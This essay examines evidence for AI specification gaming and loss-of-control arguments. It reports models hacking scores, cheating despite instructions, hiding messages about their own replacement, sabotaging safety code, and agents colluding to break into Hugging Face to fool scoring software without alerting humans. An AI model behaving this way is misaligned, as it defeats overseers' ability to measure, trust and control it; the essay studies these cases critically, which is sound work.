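Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. A computer has to calculate the reward, so the reward must depend on something measurable. Developers' goals are often hard to measure, so they use a proxy, such as the score in a game or the number of tests a program passes.

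A proxy can be a good guide to ordinary behaviour and still fail when a system pursues it hard enough. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) use the analogy of homework. Students with high marks have usually learned something, but a student who copies the answers gets the same marks. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, bases a definition of reward hacking on this kind of failure. Roughly, it happens when a proxy fits the true objective within some usual range of behaviour, but pursuing the proxy takes the system outside that range, where it does worse at the true objective.

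Stronger optimisation makes specification gaming more likely. Suppose one possible behaviour in a million exploits a loophole and scores higher than any behaviour that does the task as intended. A training process that tries a thousand behaviours at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the loophole, but one that tries ten million is almost certain to find it. Real training is more directed, but it also finds more loopholes when it searches more.

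In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic, describe the best-known example of specification gaming. OpenAI had trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the system still scored 20% more on average than human players.

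In a made-up example, a boat on the normal course hits 40 targets in a 96-second race. A boat that instead goes in circles, hitting three targets in each six-second lap, hits 48, which is 20% more.

DeepMind's researchers attribute the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving rewards on the way to a goal as well as at the end. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position *s* has a value Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s′* earns Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). If Φ is the distance covered along the course, a boat earns 50 points for going forward 50 metres and loses them when it comes back, so every circle earns zero. This works for a race because developers can measure progress along a course, but nobody has a comparable measure of progress towards good advice or well-designed software.

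By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about sixty cases of specification gaming, many of them from games and simulated robots. Their collection establishes that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, because they were looking for cases of it.

### Cheating in recent models

The boat-racing system contained no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have represented what its makers wanted. Language models can describe in detail what a user wants, so we might expect less gaming from them.

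METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that recent models exploit flaws in how their tasks are scored, which is called reward hacking. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model's code returned an answer that the scoring software had already computed, and stopped the software from timing it properly. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run.

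The difference between the two sets shows that a model has no single rate of cheating. In the research tasks, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have suggested the idea. Those tasks may also have been harder. METR's rates are probably too low, since its two detection methods together found five cases in another model's runs but agreed on only two of them.

METR then varied the instructions for one research task and ran o3 twenty times with each version. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. With only 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The people who do METR's tasks also earn more for good scores, but METR knows of only one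 who cheated in a similar way. People had simpler ways of cheating, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found similar behaviour when it had models play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from a Chimp* that o3 tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 8%. They accept the claim about o3 but criticise Palisade for also counting unexpected moves as hacks. Palisade reasoned that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might just have been playing badly.

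*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports an independent test using adapted versions of METR's and Palisade's scenarios. Again o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than some older models. Using another AI model to judge the results is a weakness, but the results agree with the earlier work, so it is unlikely that either organisation's findings were due only to how it set up its own tests.

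The most systematic study is *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which tested leading models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, the model works as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. A colleague's message suggests replacing either the email assistant or the user's assistant for Slack, a chat program. The study measured how much more often the model hid the message about replacing the email assistant than the one about replacing the Slack assistant. This comparison rules out the explanation that the model simply hides many messages.

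All the models gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so the most and two Claude models the least. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the later version gamed more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, because the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress in the complicated settings to cheat.

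In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated tests of honesty and cooperation. For example, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. The documents made cheating more likely, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

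### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
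|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to more than a year. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A risk proponent who quotes 270 hours as the model's ability is using the figure that counts cheating as success.

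METR signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, which had a legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request. A high rate of cheating is also bad publicity for OpenAI, so the company would not have invented it.

METR, Palisade, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have established that specification gaming persists in capable models, although the rate varies widely between models and tasks. Their evidence doesn't show that gaming increases with every new model, since Claude Opus 4 was newer than o1-preview but cheated less.

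### Which critics deny it?

Anyone who accuses a critic of denialism about specification gaming has to quote that critic saying that AI systems don't game their objectives. Summerfield and colleagues, who have examined research on AI misbehaviour critically and in detail, say the opposite. They write that "[t]here is a large literature reporting that models engage in specification gaming", and add that researchers see related problems in language models too.

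Other critics' main arguments are compatible with this evidence. Thorstad can accept all of it and still doubt that AI will improve explosively, and Narayanan and Kapoor can still call extinction probabilities guesses. LeCun's view that engineers needn't give machines a desire for power is harder to reconcile with it, because gaming shows that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. But cheating on a test isn't a desire for power, so he isn't denying a finding either.

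Some people may well deny that specification gaming occurs, and commentators who dismiss every report of AI misbehaviour as hype come close to doing so. A seemingly more common objection is that AI systems misbehave only when researchers tell them to. This is often a correct criticism of particular experiments, but METR's results contradict it as a general claim, because o3 cheated even when METR told it not to.

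### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, writing at the UK AI Security Institute, direct that criticism at research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without checking how often meaningful combinations would occur by chance.

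The psychologist Herbert Terrace also hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language. But when he recorded Nim's interactions with the trainers and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange, with the signs in no particular order. He may have learned only that making many signs brought food sooner, which Summerfield and colleagues compare to reward hacking. After Terrace published, funding for the research collapsed.

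According to Summerfield and colleagues, research on scheming has four weaknesses. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one widely cited study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and found that it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, but the result is equally consistent with the model following instructions.

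Many experiments also depend on a menacing story. Researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then to shut itself down. The model sometimes keeps working, and they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another is better. The model would probably waver between them in the same way, but nobody would regard this as a threat to humanity.

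They anticipate the reply that anecdotes are enough if we are worried about the worst case, and answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be an honest mistake, and we can tell whether the player is cheating only by seeing whether it happens again. They also anticipate the reply that we should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. They object that the importance of a danger shouldn't change how we assess the evidence for it. I think they are right, though this doesn't rule out precautions.

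They concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, keep getting more capable, so a study that waited for every possible control condition could be useless by the time it appeared. They still think researchers have sacrificed too much rigour for speed.

Researchers on scheming have largely accepted the criticism. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions (2025)* lists it among the field's limitations, and *Scheming in the wild (2026)* agrees that the experiments are unrealistic and often test no hypothesis. The second paper still finds the behaviour "genuinely concerning" and proposes collecting incidents from real use, which would avoid contrived stories. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence (2026)* extends the criticism to methods that look for deception inside a model, citing work in which they found convincing but false explanations even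 in networks with random settings. Promoters of a pseudotheory would be unlikely to accept their critics' main objections in this way.

The criticism applies much less to the research on specification gaming. METR reported rates, varied its instructions and compared models with people, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built controls into their settings. *Lessons from a Chimp* respects this difference, but people who cite the paper to dismiss all reports of AI misbehaviour overlook it.

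### What drove the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that was not designed to study scheming. OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI.

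In the test, each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would check their records for rule violations, so they searched for ways to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked.

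Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scoring software and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators judged the scoring software to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's first explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

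This is specification gaming on a large scale, because the agents pursued a passing score instead of the skill the test was supposed to measure. But the usual account doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to give information to the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done so. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigation did not cover how it arose in training.

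The exact numbers make these findings look more certain than they are. The investigators had too many records to read, so they relied on AI agents for most of the analysis and couldn't inspect all the classifications. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and acknowledge that it might have made errors, described the agents too charitably or lied. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the other model, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the results may not apply to the products people use.

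### Does cheating show intent?

"Intent" can mean that a system acts on information its user wouldn't approve of, or that it secretly pursues lasting goals of its own. The evidence for these two kinds of intent is very different.

After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR takes this as a sign that the model was aware of cheating. But the answers show only that o3 could classify the plan correctly when asked, not that this classification played any part when it made the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

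The records from the Hugging Face attack are stronger evidence because agents wrote about the rules while breaking them. One agent reasoned that attacking an outside company was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended, and that ethical doubts seldom restrained them. However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 records found at most six in which an agent considered doing so.

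Researchers disagree about how far we can trust such written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave a model a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the model's answer, but the model mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. METR partly addresses this problem in its progress report for June to August 2025, which found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this. An attack that lasts days requires a lot of reasoning, so the agents' records are probably a better guide than a model's explanation of a multiple-choice answer.

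There is good evidence that some systems correctly describe what their users want and then act otherwise, but it is not established that they have lasting secret goals. The agents at OpenAI often tried to get past automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. A commenter on a copy of a Planned Obsolescence post about the attack suggested a simpler explanation, that communication and concealment may help a system that is trying very hard to complete a task.

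### From cheating to losing control

A system that games its objective tends to do things its makers don't want. A loss of control would also require ability and opportunity, which tests of gaming don't measure.

METR has been cautious about the connection. In 2025, it called the cheating it observed "relatively benign (if annoying)", because the models cheated openly and their programs usually failed in obvious ways. It worried more that training might reward models for more sophisticated deception. In 2026, it said that the danger from current models was limited more by their ability than by their inclination. But *METR's Progress Report (2026)*, which covers March to June, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. That would be more serious than cheating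 on a test, but far less serious than taking control of a company or a country.

In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. The attack shows that agents can cooperate, without anyone's permission, to do serious damage, but also that people could still stop them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents after a few days, and most of the others had already stopped running, probably because of an outside process. We can't tell from the incident whether future agents will be as easy to stop, so the claim that gaming predicts a loss of control remains contested.

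METR is partly reassured that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become *more* concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This again raises the problem of unfalsifiability, but METR has evidence that concealment can happen. OpenAI found that training a model not to exploit a task sometimes made it cheat in ways harder for a monitor to detect. METR says that deep access to a company's internal systems, instead of a short test before release, could help settle the matter.

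### Tanks, drones and a blind customer

Some of the most popular stories about AI misbehaviour are false or misleading. In one, the US Army trains a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks. It works perfectly on the researchers' photographs but fails in the field, because all the pictures with tanks were taken in cloudy weather and the network had learned to recognise clouds. The details vary between tellings, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who traced many versions, found no reliable record of the original event. Yudkowsky retold the story in 2008, but warned that he had never found the source.

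Researchers have documented real cases of the same failure. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues showed that a network for detecting pneumonia could identify which hospital an X-ray came from and use this to improve its predictions. Writers can therefore explain the problem without the tank story. Those who present that story as history are careless, though they are right that networks can fail in this way.

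The drone story is worse because it seemed to report a military test. In May 2023, the US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission for some attacks, he said, the drone killed the operator. News organisations around the world repeated this. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. He still thought the outcome plausible, and it may be, but a thought experiment can't be evidence that the behaviour occurs.

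Summerfield and colleagues criticise a third story, which is true but usually incomplete. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model pretended to be blind and persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computers. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Nobody has published the full instructions, so we don't know whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

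A proponent who repeats the drone story after the correction is neglecting refuting information in Hansson's sense. But discarding all three stories would not weaken the evidence that AI systems game their objectives, because none of the measurements depend on the stories.

### Do proponents ignore the remedies?

Proponents could also mislead people by reporting the failures but not what helps prevent them. In 2016, OpenAI suggested having systems learn from human demonstrations and feedback. Developers later trained language models with human feedback on a large scale, which made the models far more useful. This training also gave the models a new proxy to game, since flattering people is one way to win their approval.

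Several newer methods partly work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed substantially less when they could withdraw from an impossible task, or when the instructions forbade exploiting a particular flaw. Laidlaw's method rewards a system for a high score and for staying close to ordinary behaviour, and it did better than existing methods in his experiments. Anthropic's researchers told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating mostly stopped spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour.

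Monitoring also helps. METR wrote instructions for a classifier that looks for cheating in a model's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that they contained reasoning about cheating. It recommends using such a monitor to find and close loopholes rather than to punish the model, because punishment might teach the model to cheat less visibly.

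Many of the people who developed and published these remedies take AI risk seriously, so it would be wrong to accuse the leading proponents of ignoring the remedies. The accusation would be fair against a writer who cites o3's behaviour as proof that nobody can control gaming but doesn't mention that other models did it much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come needlessly close to overstatement when they call gaming "a fundamental challenge" of this kind of training, because they compared only four pairs of models and their own remedies helped. Critics who treat the problem as solved understate it, since most of these remedies were already public when METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested.

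## Hypothesis or doctrine: how each side holds the disputed conclusion

Nobody knows whether AI systems will escape human control, so a person can reasonably put forward either answer as a hypothesis. A person meets Hansson's criterion of pretence by instead presenting their answer as the most reliable knowledge there is. To judge whether leading proponents and critics do this, we have to examine how certain they claim to be in their writing, what evidence they would accept against their view, and how they answered criticism.

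How people answer criticism matters because it can distinguish between people who are equally wrong. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson compares a palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a creationist who thinks people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The palaeontologist will discuss her colleagues' objections and probably give in if they are strong, whereas the creationist will avoid the crucial objections with evasions built into creationism.

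### The argument in seven premises

Risk proponents state the loss-of-control argument in various ways. The version below separates findings, which researchers have observed, from conjectures, which they infer or expect. There may still be good reasons for a conjecture.

| | Premise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems can complete much longer and harder tasks than they could a few years ago | Finding |
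| 2 | Developers will build systems that are better than people at planning, research and persuasion | Conjecture |
| 3 | Training sometimes produces behaviour that developers didn't intend | Finding |
| 4 | Training will give these more capable systems lasting goals that conflict with what people want | Conjecture |
| 5 | A system with such goals will try to gain power and resist correction | Conjecture |
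| 6 | People won't find and correct the problem while they still can | Conjecture |
| 7 | The system will take control, and people won't get it back | Conjecture |

If all seven premises are true, people lose control of AI. The two findings support premises 2 and 4 but don't prove them.

Some proponents take premise 2 for granted. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes an imaginary speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without explaining why anyone will soon be able to clone one. The complaint is fair when speakers skip the explanation. But premise 2 is a conjecture with evidence behind it. AI researchers have years of measurements of AI systems' growing ability, whereas geneticists have no measurements of cloned animals getting closer to a *Tyrannosaurus* every few months.

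The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is larger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) defend it in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having offspring, yet people came to love ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the selection process. They expect training to produce equally unpredictable desires in AI.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like the way a brain learns. They argue that a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably come to think so too. S.K., in the pseudonymous commentary *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers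 that cultures have also taught people to avoid extramarital sex, with much less success. Barnett and colleagues have found a weakness in the comparison with evolution, but we can't predict from their comparison with children what training will do to a system far more capable than any that exists.

Premise 6 depends on whether people can learn from failures in weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a gap between systems too weak to kill us and systems that could. In their view, engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, "on the first try". Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and people could observe problems and correct them.

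The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports them on one point, because it was a serious and visible failure in systems that people could still stop. We don't know whether corrections that work on such systems will work on much stronger ones.

A Lawfare review calls the book's central thesis unproven for similar reasons. It identifies three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. These correspond roughly to premises 4, 7 and 6.

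How much this matters depends on how strongly a person states the conclusion. If each of the five conjectures had a 90% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion by this route, someone would need to be about 99% sure of each step. A person who says only that people *may* lose control needs each step to be plausible.

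Yudkowsky answers this kind of calculation by arguing that the outcome of a process can be easier to predict than its steps. Nobody can say which moves the chess program Stockfish will make against a beginner, but everybody knows it will win. This is a good reason to accept premise 7 if a vastly more capable system is already working against us. It doesn't support premise 4, because we already know Stockfish is trying to win, and the dispute is over whether AI will try to beat us.

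### How certain are Yudkowsky and Soares?

In a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In the table's terms, they present premise 4 as practically certain.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book's title wasn't meant to express "complete certitude". It compares the title to warning a friend who is about to drink poison that he will die, although a doctor might just save him. The page still calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, and compares discussing the exceptions to playing "philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic".

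This qualification doesn't exempt them from the criterion of pretence. Scientists don't claim complete certainty either, and a doctrine can meet the criterion if its proponents merely present it as the best knowledge there is. The comparison with poison presents the conclusion this way. We know that a poison kills because it has killed people before, and nobody has comparable knowledge of superhuman AI.

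Hansson's criterion doesn't require insincerity, though the word "pretence" may suggest it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a disagreement between MIRI (Yudkowsky and Soares's institute) and people who prefer a more cautious message. Both groups believe what they say, and each thinks its own style persuades more people. A sincere believer who tries to give the public an impression of settled knowledge still meets the criterion.

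On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares limited the prediction of disaster to superhuman AI built soon, with anything like modern methods and our present understanding of AI. So he and Yudkowsky would presumably change their minds if researchers came to understand AI much better. It is less clear what evidence from existing systems they would accept against their view.

On that point they treat good and bad behaviour differently. In an online appendix that Barnett and colleagues quote, they list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. They say these look "just like" what their theory of alien drives predicts. But they say good behaviour isn't much evidence about an AI system's real motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly.

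Suppose testers have a 60% chance of finding dangerous behaviour in a new model if AI has alien drives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Finding such behaviour then favours the theory that AI has alien drives by three to one. A clean result has a probability of 40% if the theory is true and 80% if it is false, so it counts against the theory by two to one. Anyone who accepts the first inference must also accept the second.

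If misbehaviour had a 3% chance when the theory is true and a 1% chance when it is false, finding it would still favour the theory by three to one. Good behaviour would be almost no evidence against the theory, so dismissing it would be justified. But Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts misbehaviour, and a theory that gives it a 3% chance does not. Yudkowsky himself explained the underlying rule in 2007, when he criticized Earl Warren for arguing in 1942 that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign.

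S.K. offers a better defence. No current AI system could survive without people, so even one with hostile goals would gain nothing by rebelling. The theory therefore doesn't predict rebellions yet, and we shouldn't count their absence against it. This defence is consistent, but it means the most important part of the theory will remain untested until AI systems can survive without people, when a test would be dangerous.

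Barnett and colleagues overstate their case when they say that all six kinds of misbehaviour are "distinctly human" and that none of them therefore supports the theory. S.K. mentions GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is hard to describe as a normal human drive. Even entirely human drives wouldn't be very reassuring, since people have committed genocide. Barnett and colleagues also have a financial interest in the dispute, because critics attack their own work on AI. But they accept the findings that AI systems flatter people and hack their rewards.

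Critics compare the book's method to theology and contrast it with science, in which being wrong is normal. Yudkowsky and Soares have answered objections at length on their website, which is more than most promoters of a pseudotheory do. But someone can answer every objection without saying which one would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares present their conclusion as the best knowledge available, so they meet the criterion of pretence, and they claim much more certainty than the two findings in the table support.

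### One sentence and six probabilities

The extinction statement of May 2023 reads very differently. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the statement with the signatures of hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

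The signatories assumed there is a risk, but they gave no probability, date or theory of how extinction would happen. The center introduced the statement as a way to "open up discussion". A person could sign it while thinking extinction is very unlikely, just as one can support preparations for a nuclear war without expecting one. The statement therefore doesn't meet the criterion of pretence. Its brevity is also a weakness, since it gives no reasons that readers could check.

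The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book first warns that the scramble to build superhuman AI "will end humanity unless we change course", then mentions a 2023 open letter in which hundreds of scientists warned of the risk of extinction. People can agree that a danger deserves attention without agreeing that it will kill everyone, so the description uses support for a modest claim to promote a much stronger one.

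Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), reaches a definite probability but makes it easy to attack by dividing the argument into six premises and giving a probability for each. For example, he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build and afford AI systems that plan, understand their situation and have advanced abilities. He gave a 40% chance that such systems will be much harder to build if they must not seek power than if they do seek it but still look attractive to use. Multiplying all six figures gave about 5%.

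Carlsmith called his figures "rough subjective credences", meaning degrees of belief. He asked others to review the report and published their reviews, which included their own estimates. Soares put the probability above 75%, while Thorstad put it far below 1%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

All the doubts about multiplying uncertain steps apply to Carlsmith's 5%, and its doubling in a year shows how unstable such figures are. But he treated his figures as a hypothesis, presenting them as his opinions, telling readers exactly where to disagree, and giving space to people who disagreed strongly. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists his later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* among critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so one can't hold all risk proponents responsible for the book's certainty.

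### Andreessen's essay and LeCun's interviews

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Near the beginning, he says that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" rather than a small risk, because he says AI isn't alive, has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster will.

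Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. No experiment can show that a category error is true, so he has ruled out evidence against his view in advance. Yet he calls the risk proponents unscientific because they don't say what would falsify their hypothesis. Hansson finds this double standard among denialists.

In October 2023, Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that slowing AI will cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Much of the manifesto is sentences beginning "We believe", and it doesn't reply in detail to critics of his earlier essay. Andreessen accepts some dangers, such as criminals and hostile governments using AI. But on whether AI could turn against people, he meets the criterion of pretence at least as clearly as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

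LeCun is just as blunt in interviews. In 2023, he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether AI might soon become smart enough to endanger humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." Taken alone, these remarks suggest that the opposite view has no serious defenders.

LeCun has given his reasons elsewhere, though, and defended them against strong opponents. In a 2019 online debate, Stuart Russell argued that a robot ordered to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without building in safeguards.

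Evidence can support or weaken this argument against premises 4 and 6. METR found that OpenAI's o3 kept cheating after METR told it not to, which weakens the argument somewhat by showing that a simple safeguard can fail. LeCun has also said that before we worry about controlling machines smarter than us, we need at least a hint of a design for one that is smarter than a house cat. This suggests that such a design might change his mind, although he could easily keep denying that any particular system meets the standard. He is more confident than the evidence justifies, but he has exposed his view to criticism in a way that Andreessen hasn't.

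### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of extinction too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world, but over decades, because companies and public services adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can and should remain in control of AI.

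At the start of "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they are "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and that they haven't tried to answer every counterargument. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative but don't say it is impossible. They recommend making society more resilient, partly because this would help even if they turned out to be wrong.

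Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions could fail within a few years. They would be wrong about how slowly people adopt technology if hospitals, banks and factories handed most of their work to AI systems soon after those systems became available. In November 2025, they published a list of points on which they and the *AI 2027* team agreed. Both groups agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that strong artificial general intelligence would *not* be a normal technology if people built it and used it widely in the near future.

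Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with their opponents on this last point, which is a condition under which their own thesis would fail. They hold a confident view of the future, but they don't present it as knowledge that only the ignorant could reject. So their essay doesn't meet the criterion of pretence, even though they doubt the danger about as much as Andreessen's readers might.

### Theories that AI must be safe

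Some people think AI must be safe because of what intelligence is or what machines are. If they teach this as established fact, are they denying science or promoting a pseudotheory?

One theory is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Yudkowsky believed something like this when he was young, but later concluded that a mind can understand what people value without caring about it.

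Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding a moral truth necessarily motivates a person to act on it, so the theory isn't absurd, but it has little evidence behind it. Some very intelligent people have been cruel. When Anthropic's researchers taught a model to cheat on programming tests, it also started to sabotage safety research, with no apparent loss of intelligence. The claim that today's AI systems always behave better as they get more capable contradicts findings like these. There are no findings about future superintelligence to contradict, so somebody who teaches that it must be kind is promoting a pseudotheory.

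The other theory is Andreessen's, that machines can't have goals. If "goal" means a conscious desire, perhaps no machine has one, but this doesn't make machines safe, because Stockfish beats people at chess without wanting anything. "Goal" can also mean a result that a system works towards, changing its behaviour when something gets in the way, and it is established that machines have goals in this sense. A toaster doesn't, because it tries nothing else when someone unplugs it, but OpenAI's agents looked for another way to pass when their tasks were impossible.

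So the theory is either irrelevant to the danger or false. A person who insists on the false version in 2026 rejects well-documented facts about existing systems, which is science denialism on that narrow point. The larger doctrine, that AI can never turn against people, is a pseudotheory because its proponents offer their own account of all possible machines. Andreessen published his essay before AI agents were common, but chess programs had already pursued goals in the second sense for decades.

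### Precaution without proof

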